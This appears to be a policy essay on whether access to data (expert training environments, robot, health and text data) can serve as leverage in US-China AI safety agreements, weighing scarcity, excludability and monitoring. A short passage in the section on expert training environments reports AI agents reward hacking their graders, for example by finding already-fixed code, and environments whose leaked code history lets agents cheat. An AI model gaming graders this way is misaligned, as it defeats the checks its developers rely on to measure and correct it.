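# Data access as leverage in international AI safety agreements

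## The proposal and the argument behind it

A data lever is one state's ability to change another state's conduct by granting, limiting or ending the other's access to data. Anyone who wants rival powers to accept limits on advanced AI has to offer them something in return. The usual offer is access to computing chips, which are physical, countable and hard to make. Data is a less familiar candidate, but AI systems learn from it, some of it is hard to get, and states differ a good deal in what they have.

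Suppose country A has a national health service with forty years of linked patient records, covering scans, prescriptions, test results and outcomes. Country B has strong AI labs but no such records, because its hospitals keep separate files in incompatible formats. This is a data asymmetry, meaning that one side has useful data that the other lacks and cannot quickly produce. B's labs want to train medical models on the records, and A agrees on the condition that they declare every training run above a certain size before it starts and that B lets inspectors check the declarations. B's engineers never receive a copy of the records. Instead, they send a model to a data centre in A, train it there and take the trained model home, an arrangement called "training in place". New records arrive every month, so next year's model can be better than this year's. If inspectors find a large undeclared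 run, A's data centre stops accepting work from B.

B then has conditional access, which continues only while B keeps its obligation. The cut-off loss is what B would lose over a stated period if the data centre ended that access. The scheme depends on B caring enough about this loss to keep its obligation.

The promise itself resembles one in Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), in which the United States and China each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and a jointly governed technical body monitors it. In Daley's version, neither side receives data for complying. Each accepts monitoring because it gets warning of the other's progress. Daley concedes that this bargain has little to offer a state that expects its lead to be large and lasting. An additional incentive might persuade such a state to join, but only if it provides something the state lacks.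 If the leading AI power also has the best data, it can offer that data in exchange for promises from the country behind it, but the data does nothing to restrain the leader.

### Where data enters

Building an AI model takes four main inputs. Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run models. Data means the examples from which a model learns. Algorithms are the designs of the model and of the training procedure, and skilled people invent those designs, choose the data and run the operation. The inputs partly substitute for one another. A better algorithm achieves the same ability with less compute, which is one reason Daley doubts that a compute threshold can permanently measure what a model can do. A lab that is short of data can use compute to generate synthetic data with a model or a simulation, or it can train on the outputs of someone else's model (distillation).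 So a state that cuts off a rival's data may only push the rival to spend more on a substitute.

A model is a large collection of adjustable numbers. During training, a program feeds it an example, measures how far its output is from the right one, shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The model keeps the adjusted numbers after training, so it can run without the examples. This matters a great deal for leverage because B's model will still read scans well the day after A closes the data centre.

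Data plays a somewhat different part in each stage of training. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a huge collection of web pages, books and computer code, often mixed with images and other material. Quantity matters a lot at this stage, and much of the material is public. Post-training then teaches specific skills and conduct, using datasets that are far smaller and cost more per item. These include example answers written by specialists, pairs of answers with a human judgement of which is better, and problems with solutions that a program can check. They also include training environments, which are simulated workplaces or tasks where an AI agent practises and is graded automatically.

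Data can also enter after training, when a finished model looks things up in a database while answering a question. A's patient records could serve at any of these points, as bulk training data for a medical model, as diagnostic exercises with known outcomes, or as a reference library that doctors in B consult through the model. If A cuts off access, B keeps most of what its model learned in training but immediately loses the reference library.

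### Payment and evidence

Data serves two purposes in an agreement like this one, and discussions of "data sharing" tend to conflate them. A supplies patient records to B as an incentive, since B wants them and A can stop supplying them. B's labs also give logs to the inspectors as evidence, which B would prefer not to do.

B's reluctance is reasonable. In Daley's agreement, labs, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters keep tamper-evident records of chip use. The monitoring body compares these with chip inventories and asks for access to a site when something looks wrong. Even summary records leak information, since a series of them may reveal how often a lab runs experiments, and patterns of chip outages may reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. The inspected side also has to worry that a rival could store the records and infer more from them in a few years,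 with better analytic tools.

Data access granted as evidence of compliance can unintentionally become a concession. An inspector who wants to confirm what a model learned from may need to look at the training data, and if the inspector's government keeps a copy, B has given up an asset and received nothing in return. Daley proposes "filterability", a design in which monitors receive the compliance claim separately from everything else, and the inspected party can verify what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. Daley writes that it is still conjecture whether anyone can build this for large-scale compute against a hostile state.

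A treaty could use data as a reward or as proof of compliance without using it as both. For example, it could offer chips as the reward and use training logs to verify compliance. Or it could offer access to data in return for a promise that inspectors verify by counting chips.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most here, have begun to talk, and so far they have discussed information as evidence, or as something weaker than evidence. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to launch new talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). By early September, Washington had suggested that labs in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to a source in Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety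 Talks* (2026).

On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent described this as a channel for communication and nothing like a treaty. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Those controls are what Beijing has most consistently wanted to renegotiate, so the US had ruled out the obvious concession before either side had stated its terms.

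Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a dialogue on AI and a bilateral channel for AI incidents during Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official wording from both governments, which describes the dialogue's purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The White House text uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI", because the Trump administration prefers that name. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

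The dialogue omits more than it includes. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that it contains no commitment to slow AI development. Public statements don't specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Ahead of the November round, a Chinese commentary, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"), said the two sides still had to define a major risk, choose which incidents to report and how fast, and decide what to do about a government that fails to report.

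Neither part of the published wording makes anything of value depend on good conduct. Yet the same summit dealt with access to scarce goods. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes continuing American efforts to restore supplies of rare earths, the metals on which China imposed export controls in response to US tariffs. Both governments know how to use access as leverage, but they have not yet done so for AI safety.

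Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, the two agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is a substantive commitment, but Bessent described no way to check it and nothing either side would lose by breaking it. In the same week, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

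It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place as a separate session. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) had previewed a "superintelligence" dialogue in Shenzhen that would share testing methods and set up the alert channel, so Washington may count the summit itself as that exchange. But Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the US-China AI dialogue should discuss next"), published on 24 November, carried a note that still described the next round as set for November. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session or a postponement by early December. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

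### Seven premises

For a data lever to do what these talks have not attempted, seven things have to be true.

1. The data is scarce, in the sense that the recipient cannot buy, collect or generate a good substitute at a bearable cost. If this is false, the recipient has no reason to promise much for it.
2. One side has the data and the other does not. If both have it, there is nothing to sell, and if each has a different part, the likely result is a swap with no safety promise attached.
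3. The holder can withhold it. Where a private vendor, a thief or a third country can supply the same data, the recipient gets the goods without the obligation.
4. The data's value to the recipient lasts only while access lasts. Otherwise the recipient can train its model, take it home and then break the promise.
5. The holder can tie access to an obligation. A government that cannot direct the hospitals or firms that own the data, or that would suffer more than its rival from a cut-off, is making an empty threat.
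6. The holder can detect a breach. If it cannot, access carries on whatever the recipient does, and the payment has become a gift.
7. The trade leaves the world safer. If the data speeds up a rival's dangerous capabilities by more than the promise restrains them, the deal is a bad one even when the other six premises hold.

Several of these fit into one rough inequality. Let *L* be the cut-off loss, *G* what the recipient gains by cheating, and *p* the probability that the holder detects the cheating and then really does end access. A recipient that cares about nothing else keeps its promise as long as

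*p* × *L* > *G*.

If cheating is worth 10 units and the chance of detection followed by a cut-off is one in four, the cut-off loss has to exceed 40. The inequality leaves out reputation and retaliation, which real governments also weigh, but it still shows how the premises depend on one another. Scarcity, asymmetry and the power to withhold determine how large *L* is at the start. Whether it stays large depends on the fourth premise, which data meets much less well, it seems, than most things states trade. A dataset that changes hands once is a stock, and *L* falls towards zero once the recipient has trained on it. Data that the holder continually produces and renews is a flow, which can keep *L* large for as long as models can learn something from the new material that they could not learn from the old. Ukraine's battlefield data is the best-known example of a flow.

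The probability *p* depends on both instruments and politics. Daley recalls the 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but both numbers were judgements about how much doubt a government could tolerate, not the results of a technical calculation. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests. Timing also matters, because if inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after the lab has finished and copied the model, closing the data centre punishes the breach but does not undo it. Daley therefore wants graduated penalties, including the suspension of reciprocal market access. Ending access to data would be a similar penalty.

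The requirement that the trade leave the world safer is in tension with the requirement that the data be scarce and valuable. The more a dataset improves the recipient's models, the larger *L* becomes and the more leverage the holder has, but that improvement may be what the holder fears. Medical records may avoid this problem, since a model that reads scans better is not obviously more dangerous. If the data makes AI agents better at writing software or running long projects unsupervised, it is much harder to see how the holder could reward its rival without also making it more dangerous.

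## Which data is scarce, and who holds it

The first premise, scarcity, comes down to replacement cost: what a rival would have to spend in money, time and compute to produce something equally useful. This cost puts a ceiling on the cut-off loss *L*, because a state that loses access can choose to build a substitute. If *C* is what the substitute costs and *D* is what the state forgoes while it waits, then

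*L* ≤ *C* + *D*.

Suppose an American firm sells a Chinese lab a simulated office in which AI agents practise filing expense claims, and the lab could build its own version in two months for $300,000. If the sale ended, the lab would have to spend that money, and its progress on expense claims would be slower for two months. No government would open its data centres to inspectors to avoid such a small loss. If the lab relied on American firms for ten thousand such simulations, and nobody else could make them well, the loss might be large enough to affect the government's decision. The test therefore has to consider the whole supply of simulations, because almost any single one can be replaced.

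One dataset can substitute for another if a model learns the same thing from it, even if the two look different. How hard data is to replace also depends on the buyer. A small country without AI labs would find nearly everything expensive to replace, but it has no frontier training to restrain. The United States and China are the hard cases because both have money and many engineers and specialists.

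### Public text

People expected pre-training text to run out first. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that language models would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032 if training sets kept growing at the same pace.

The early end of that window has arrived, and people in the industry talk as if the forecast has come true. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* ("The hidden world of large-model data"; Z Finance, 2026) describes the good human writing on the public web as almost entirely used up. *Is My Messenger Chat Training AI?* (Financial News, 2026) reports interviews by The Information, a technology publication, with about 20 founders, data brokers and financial advisers. According to these interviews, AI companies have absorbed most of what is online and now buy other firms' internal chats, emails, meeting recordings and code-change histories.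 Neither article measures how much text is left. Models have kept improving anyway, in large part because labs put more effort into post-training.

Even if labs ran out of new public text, it would not become a source of leverage, because American and Chinese labs have crawled the same web. By the counts that Z Finance cites, English accounts for more than 52% of the world's public web text and Chinese for about 1.3%, but Chinese labs can crawl English pages as easily as American labs can. China lacks good open text in Chinese, because its large apps keep the best material off the open web and machine-written rewrites clutter the pages that remain. The United States cannot do much about that shortage by granting or refusing access to anything.

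Private corporate records are harder to get, since the buyer has to find a willing company and pay it. But Chinese companies produce emails and work logs too, and Chinese labs are already bidding for them. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) ("The ferocious AI data companies") describes an app founder who asked a friend at the Chinese lab DeepSeek where models were heading. The friend replied that selling the app's user data would be a better business than the app.

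### Expert demonstrations and training environments

The case for scarcity is most plausible for post-training data. For Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at AI labs and at the start-ups that build training environments. One example of an environment is a copy of the Bloomberg terminal, the software that financial traders use, with simulated data inside it. In one task, the model has to find the five-year growth rate of each company on a list, and an automatic grader checks its answers. The model attempts the task many times, and the training program strengthens whatever the successful attempts had in common. The model learns nothing if all the attempts succeed or all fail, so labs want tasks that it solves occasionally. Interviewees mentioned a minimum success rate of 2% to 3%, and one would drop a task once the model solved it about 70% of the time.

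The prices are modest by industry standards. A replica of a website costs around $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging software Slack costs about $300,000. A single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, though rare software engineering tasks cost $20,000. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter.

Compute can cost more than the task does. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* gives the arithmetic for a model that makes 64 attempts at a task, writing 500,000 tokens (fragments of words) each time, at $15 per million tokens:

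0.5 × $15 × 64 = $480 for one training run.

If a lab reuses the task in five runs, it spends $2,400. Mechanize sells training environments and would like labs to buy expensive ones, and the 500,000-token figure is projected from a trend. Still, it seems right that a faulty task wastes computing time worth more than the task itself. That waste hurts most in a country short of chips.

Buyers pay four to five times as much for an exclusive sale as for a shared one, according to two founders whom Barber and Denain interviewed separately. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) treats this premium as a sign of how much an advantage over rivals is worth. That may be so, but the premium could also compensate the vendor for giving up sales to other labs. In a market with a handful of large customers, four or five times the ordinary price is roughly what the vendor would have earned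 by selling to all of them.

The difficulty of quality control is better evidence of scarcity. Barber and Denain's interviewees found experts fairly easy to recruit but hard to manage. Contractors paste in answers from chatbots. Agents learn to cheat the grader (reward hacking), for instance by looking up a later version of the code where the bug is already fixed. One founder described repairing a grader many times before it could withstand this. Even careful work can contain serious faults. Huxiu notes that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, and that a check of 138 of its problems found such faults in 59.4%.

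Four American companies have more than 75% of this market, by one industry count that Dagher cites. Mercor, a San Francisco company that hires professionals to write and grade tasks, took in $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, according to financial documents that Weinberg and Hornstein describe in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% came from companies that build AI models. Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, now brings in revenue from AI training at a rate of nearly $1 billion a year, Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*.

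These firms have accumulated mostly experience. Labs find out what a model still cannot do, order data to fill the gap, and come back when the model fails at something else. Dagher argues that years of this have left a few vendors with knowledge that others cannot easily copy. Dagher's example is an evaluation suite for which Mercor brought together 256 former consultants, bankers and corporate lawyers. Each spent five to ten days building simulated firms, for a total of 1,280 to 2,560 working days. Any large country could find that much skilled labour, so the scarce part must be knowing what to ask these workers to do and how to check the result.

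### American sales to Chinese labs

Chinese labs seem to buy a good deal of American expert data, as they presumably would if it were impossible to replace. In August 2026, Forbes put the six largest Chinese AI labs' spending with American data-labelling companies at $500 million a year.

The evidence for the figure is thin. Roko's Basilisk's *The $500M Side Door*, a newsletter article about the Forbes report, traces it to two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who drew on estimates of the market's size from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The account includes no invoices, and the entrepreneurs work in an industry that benefits from looking large. The figure also covers data labelling in general, and EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that Forbes gave no separate amount for training environments.

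The two vendors whose sales to China are partly known account for perhaps 15% of the estimate. Mercor drew about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese labs, according to Roko's Basilisk. Its gross revenue of $614 million over six months suggests that these sales are worth roughly $25 million a year. AfterQuery has at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. Surge AI, which had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024, could account for much of the rest, but it does not disclose its customers.

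Z Finance puts China's whole budget for core high-end data at one to two billion yuan, or roughly $150 million to $300 million. This conflicts with the American figure of $500 million spent abroad by six labs, unless much of that money goes on simpler labelling or the two sources are counting different things. It seems safest to say that the trade is worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that spending on advanced training environments is quite possibly much smaller.

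The evidence that the trade exists is firmer. EconoTimes reports that in November 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk linked nine companies to work for Chinese labs, though the type of work and the strength of the evidence varied. ChinaTalk had seen data indicating that Mercor sold software engineering environments to Alibaba. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that Surge AI sold environments to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these played a major part in improving the labs' models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Neither Surge AI nor the two labs have confirmed this.

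In a September guide, Mercor described training a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model on 1,928 tasks prepared by its specialists. On a separate set of 480 tasks, the model's first-attempt success rate rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. The guide does not identify Alibaba as the buyer. At the prices Barber and Denain collected, 1,928 tasks would cost between about $390,000 and $3.9 million, and Mechanize's estimate would add about $4.6 million in compute. Less than $10 million is a good price for an improvement of eleven percentage points, and it is low enough that a determined buyer could pay for several failed attempts at making its own tasks.

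Chinese labs gain time as well. American vendors develop methods on custom projects for labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, then use those methods to make standard packages they can sell to several buyers. Roko's Basilisk argues that a Chinese lab that buys such a package skips months of trial and error. In the inequality, the delay *D* probably matters more than the money *C*.

Mercor, which sells AI training data, plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese model developers as clients, according to Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* ("AI-market billionaires fall out over Mercor") reports that the founders of its competitors Scale AI and Micro1 criticised Mercor for selling to Chinese clients. Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone copy American models. There are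 also proposals to restrict such sales.

### China's own expert-data industry

A cut-off could hurt China for months or for years, depending on how fast it could fill the gap. Dagher quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026 and found "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one. But in a passage quoted by bayesiansapien (2026), Lambert also reported that Chinese labs consider the data on offer relatively poor and often find it better to build environments themselves, with researchers spending a meaningful share of their own time on the work. If the labs can meet their needs this way, the lack of a data industry constrains them less.

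The domestic suppliers look bad. Z Finance describes an order from a Beijing lab that budgeted five million yuan for 100,000 questions and answers in law, medicine and programming, or 50 yuan each. The main contractor kept nearly 40% and passed the work to a subcontractor at 30 yuan an item. The subcontractor passed it on at 12 to 15 yuan, and the students who wrote the answers received 1.5 to 3 yuan. Because the lab could check only 3% to 5% of the items, the contractors polished the first 5% and generated the rest with scripts.

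The environments that Chinese vendors sell also have faults. CMLKevin and Sun (2026) report in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that two-thirds of the environments the Chinese company Xiaomi released with one of its models leaked information through their code history, which an agent could exploit to cheat. Their post is partly a pitch for an auditing service. American environments have the same problem, so the difference is one of degree.

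Z Finance blames the weakness more on habit than on lack of talent. For two years Chinese labs trained their models on the outputs of stronger ones, which was cheap and gave them no reason to pay for networks of experts. The big companies also promoted people for papers and new architectures and gave little credit for cleaning data. Yet at ByteDance's video team, senior staff did the data work themselves, and industry insiders considered the team's standards better than those of nearly every competitor, including OpenAI. If one Chinese team could do this, others can learn to, and the large companies reorganised their data departments in 2026 with that in mind.

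Chinese data companies have started to attract investment. Huxiu reports that UniPat, a data company less than a year old, was in talks to raise about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with Alibaba as the rumoured lead investor and Tencent taking part. The article puts China's data companies six months to a year behind their American counterparts. Buyers are also becoming stricter. They train a model with and without a vendor's data to see whether the data helps, and blacklist the vendor if it doesn't.

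China has plenty of professionals willing to produce AI training data. The technology publication Rest of World reported in September 2026 on platforms that pay teachers, engineers and architects to turn their daily work into training examples. Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) gives the details. Alibaba launched its platform, Siriser, in January 2026. ByteDance's Xpert, launched in 2025, says it has recruited more than 50,000 experts, though nobody outside the company has audited that number. Tasks can take several hours and generally pay 100 to 500 yuan (about $15 to $70). In June, China's National Data Administration called for specialists to do more data annotation, including scoring model outputs.

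China can obtain raw expertise cheaply. An architect in Shenzhen who has lost half her income in five years will accept a fee that few American architects would consider for explaining how to write a building proposal. The United States has a real advantage for now because China still checks that expertise poorly, but China might fix this with a year or two of practice.

### Robot data

Robot training data is scarce because no web archive records what a hand feels when it picks up an object, and collecting an hour of data takes an hour of robot operation. The data consists of camera images, joint positions and forces, usually recorded while a person steers the robot or demonstrates the task.

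China is ahead in the means of producing robot training data. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots there in 2024, more than half of the world's total. This figure somewhat overstates China's position, because a welding arm that repeats one movement generates very little data that is new to a model. State-backed training centres in several Chinese cities, where operators guide humanoid robots through household and factory tasks, are more useful. A cheaper method requires no robot. *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings* (Zhou, 2026) describes Chinese companies mobilising large numbers of people to record their own movements for robot training.

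The Chinese government appears to see an advantage in this. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a report from the commission that advises the US Congress on China, connects China's open AI models with its industrial strength and identifies data curation as a priority of its strategy. Factories that adopt cheap open models can generate new data as they operate, which can improve the models and attract more factories.

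The United States could make up most of the lost time by using more robots. In a hypothetical example, a centre with 100 robots, each recording eight hours a day on 250 days a year, collects 200,000 hours annually. An American company with 1,000 robots could match that in 25 working days. At $50,000 each, the robots would cost $50 million, plus the wages of 1,000 operators. The obstacle may be the hardware, since China makes much of the world's inexpensive robot equipment, and losing access to robots would then hurt more than losing access to recordings. Simulation also helps, though simulators still have trouble with friction, soft materials and anything that spills.

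### Health and genomic data

Money helps least in obtaining medical data. To learn which signs in a scan at fifty predict dementia at seventy, researchers have to scan people at fifty and wait twenty years. UK Biobank, a research project, recruited about half a million volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and has followed their health since. A rival that started an equivalent study today would not have comparable results until the 2040s.

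Only the follow-up is this slow. Sequencing a genome costs a few hundred dollars, and at $300 each a state could sequence half a million people for $150 million. Hospitals can collect ordinary scans within months, along with a doctor's diagnosis for each, and China's hospitals treat enormous numbers of patients. Where old records exist in incompatible formats, as in country B of the earlier example, the government can order hospitals to digitise and link them, which is expensive and tedious but takes years at most.

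This data is scarce, but the great powers' holdings are less clearly unequal. The China Kadoorie Biobank recruited more than half a million Chinese adults between 2004 and 2008, slightly before its British counterpart. The two populations differ in ancestry, diet and medical care, so researchers can learn things from each dataset that they cannot learn from the other, and both sides might gain from a swap. But several states hold large collections, so the second premise looks weak here. The United States already treats such data as sensitive. A Justice Department rule, which Dagher describes, prohibits brokers from selling Americans' genomic data in bulk to Chinese entities.

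### Distillation, synthetic data and AI-built environments

For Chinese labs, the main shortcut around missing data has so far been distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers and often on its written-out reasoning too. Z Finance writes that this quickly brought teams to 80% or 90% of the leading models' performance. It names no benchmark, but the figure matches the general impression that Chinese labs are close behind. Distillation also saves them compute. Dagher cites a finding by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that Chinese developers use the outputs of American models to make up for China's immature data industry.

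Distillation is limited because a lab that copies the leader's answers has no obvious way to surpass the leader. It also depends on access that the leader can restrict. *Eight Days in China* (White, 2026) recounts that American companies have tightened control over their interfaces and that a bill aimed at foreign distillation advanced in a House committee in April 2026. Access to openly downloadable models is harder to restrict. Some Chinese data vendors used large networks of accounts to extract reasoning from leading models and resold it as premium data. According to Z Finance, this business made several of them rich within months, and people in the industry expect it to collapse as labs learn to do the extraction themselves.

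Synthetic data can go beyond the leader's answers when a program can check whether new answers are correct. A model can write a million programming problems, attempt them all, and keep the solutions that pass the tests. Mathematics works much the same way, and Barber and Denain's interviewees describe mathematical tasks as easy to produce. Legal advice is harder because somebody has to write down what good advice looks like before a program can grade it. The only way to check a prediction about whether a patient will develop dementia is to wait. A model can generate plausible patient histories, but they won't reveal a risk factor that nobody has recorded.

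Models can also build environments. One lab researcher interviewed by Barber and Denain complained about useless website copies that people had thrown together with AI coding tools. Models have become much better at programming since then, so the software half of an environment is probably getting cheaper quickly. Vendors also use models heavily. Mercor's chief executive has said that the company spends more on tokens than on its employees, according to Dagher, who concludes that China could replace American data only by using scarce compute. This seems right, and it means that a data cut-off hurts a country more when it is also short of chips, because a country with plenty of chips can generate much of the data it needs.

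Several people who know the vendors doubt that these companies have any lasting advantage. The Information's column *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* argues that the start-ups lack a long-term defence against competitors, since labs try many vendors and individual researchers often sign their own contracts. Founders in China admitted to Z Finance that they had no technical barrier and that the real asset was knowing the person with the purchasing budget.

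This is a serious objection to buying shares in Mercor but a weaker one to using data as leverage, because the advantage that matters for leverage belongs to a country. If one American vendor can easily replace another, the United States loses nothing when customers switch between them. But whatever lets a new firm enter the market in San Francisco may also let one enter in Hangzhou. A specialist in Nairobi or Warsaw can also work for either side. *Global data empires* (Wu, 2025) describes data annotation as a market in which AI companies outsource to platforms and service firms around the world.

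### The verdict by type

Combat footage and data on dangerous pathogens may be harder to replace than most of the other types discussed here, but they raise separate questions. The estimates below for the other types are rough and assume that the United States or China is the state losing access.

| Type of data | Who holds it | Cost of replacing it | Closest substitute | Scarce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
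| Public text | Both sides | Little beyond crawling and cleaning | None needed | No |
| Private corporate records | Each country's own companies | Purchase price and legal work | Simulated workplaces | Slightly |
| Coding and mathematics tasks | American vendors and labs on both sides | $200 to $2,000 a task at market prices, and falling | Synthetic tasks with automatic checks | Barely |
| Expert demonstrations and workplace environments | Mostly American vendors | Probably hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and a year or two of practice in quality control | Distillation, in-house work, Chinese platforms | Yes, but probably not for long |
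| Robot data | China has the larger capacity to collect it | Tens of millions of dollars or more, with robots and operators | Simulation, recordings of people | Moderately |
| Health and genomic data with long follow-up | National health systems and biobanks in several countries | Years or decades, whatever the budget | Other countries' collections | Yes, but no single state controls it |

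## Whether data can be withheld and its movement monitored

Data gives a government leverage only if the government can withhold it from rivals. Economists use the term excludability for how far a holder can stop others from using a good. Patient records that are impossible to replace still give a government no leverage if a rival can get a copy from a careless university.

The earlier inequality shows how much leaks matter. Let *q* be the chance that a recipient gets the data anyway after a cut-off, whether from a thief, a reseller or a copy it kept. Its expected loss falls from *L* to (1 − *q*) × *L*, and it keeps its promise only if

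*p* × (1 − *q*) × *L* > *G*.

In the earlier example, *L* had to exceed 40. With a 50% chance of a leak, it has to exceed 80, and with a 90% chance, 400.

### How data compares with compute

Governments already restrict access to compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identifies four properties that make this possible: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain. It rates compute high on all four, but data medium on excludability and quantifiability and low on detectability and supply chain concentration.

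Detectability is how easily an outsider can notice that somebody has an input or is using it. Sastry and colleagues mention an Amazon system of 20,000 Nvidia chips. Each group of eight draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the chips draw 25.5 megawatts in total, excluding cooling. The largest sites now draw hundreds of megawatts, and they need permits, grid connections and buildings the size of several football fields. A state could still bury a data centre or hide it inside a factory, and satellite images don't show which model the chips are training. But data gives an outsider much less to look for. A big collection effort is visible, since it is hard to hide hundreds of people steering humanoid robots or a study that recruits half a million volunteers, but the resulting files look like any others once collection ends.

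The main difference between withholding compute and withholding data is that an owner who notices a break-in can lock a hacker out of a computing cluster but can't take back a copied dataset. The medium excludability rating for data seems to average two very different situations. Nobody can withhold a public web page, while a company can withhold an unpublished dataset about as well as it can keep any other secret. Once a copy escapes, the holder has to rely on contracts, intellectual property rights and criminal law, which Sastry and colleagues describe as far from perfectly effective, especially across borders.

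Quantifiability is how well somebody can measure an input and set a limit on it. Inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. They can also count the bytes in a dataset, but that count is a poor measure of its value. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker et al., 2024) found that the policy documents that mention training on "large" amounts of data never define "large". It also compared two image models on a standard test of marking out the object that a phrase describes. A model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7, higher than the 73.4 scored by one with 3 billion. The paper criticizes regulating models by size, but the same objection applies to regulating datasets by size. Any size limit written for pre-training data would have let through the small set of Mercor tasks that improved Alibaba's model.

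When a supply chain is concentrated, a government needs only a few firms to cooperate. Sastry and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and these took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Text has no such bottleneck, because everyone produces it. Expert training data looks more concentrated, since a few American companies dominate the market. That would help a government monitor sales this year. But a competitor needs only months and a few good clients to enter this market, so strict controls would probably create new suppliers abroad.

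The table uses the same scale for separate types of data. The ratings in the first two rows are from Sastry and colleagues, and the others are rough judgements.

| Input | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Concentration of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data in general | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Public text | Low | None in practice | High | Low |
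| Private corporate records | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Expert tasks and training environments | Low | Medium at first, and lower with every customer | Low, because size says little about value | Fairly high for now |
| Robot data | Medium during collection, then low | Medium | Medium, in hours recorded | Medium |
| Health and genomic data | Medium during collection, then low | High while the records stay in the holder's system | High, in people and years of follow-up | Medium |

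Health data comes closest to compute in how easily it can be withheld and monitored, mainly because hospitals and biobanks have their own reasons to restrict access to it. Training environments are harder to control than their price suggests, because their makers earn money by delivering copies to customers, and each customer is another possible source of leaks.

### Copying a dataset

*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) argues that the nature of data makes it hard to withhold and monitor. Data is non-rival, meaning one lab's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Anyone can copy it perfectly at almost no cost. It takes little hardware to store, and encryption can disguise it in transit. Adversaries can also tamper with it or recover parts of it from a model trained on it.

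Because data is non-rival, stealing it is easy and hard to notice. Copying a dataset leaves the original in place, so the owner may never find out, whereas an inventory will show that a thousand diverted chips are missing.

The quantities are small by the standards of modern storage. Suppose a pre-training collection contains 15 trillion tokens and each takes up 4 bytes. That makes 60 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. A 10-gigabit link, which an ordinary business can rent, carries 10 billion bits a second, and a byte is 8 bits:

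60 × 10¹² × 8 ÷ 10¹⁰ = 48,000 seconds, or about 13 hours.

Other datasets work out as follows on the same link, assuming it runs at full speed. The sizes are illustrations.

| Dataset | Size | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 written expert answers of 10 kilobytes each | 1 gigabyte | Less than a second |
| 2,000 software tasks of 1 gigabyte each | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes |
| 15 trillion tokens of text | 60 terabytes | 13 hours |
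| A million hours of video at 1 gigabyte an hour | 1 petabyte | 9 days |
| Half a million raw genomes of 50 gigabytes each | 25 petabytes | About 230 days |

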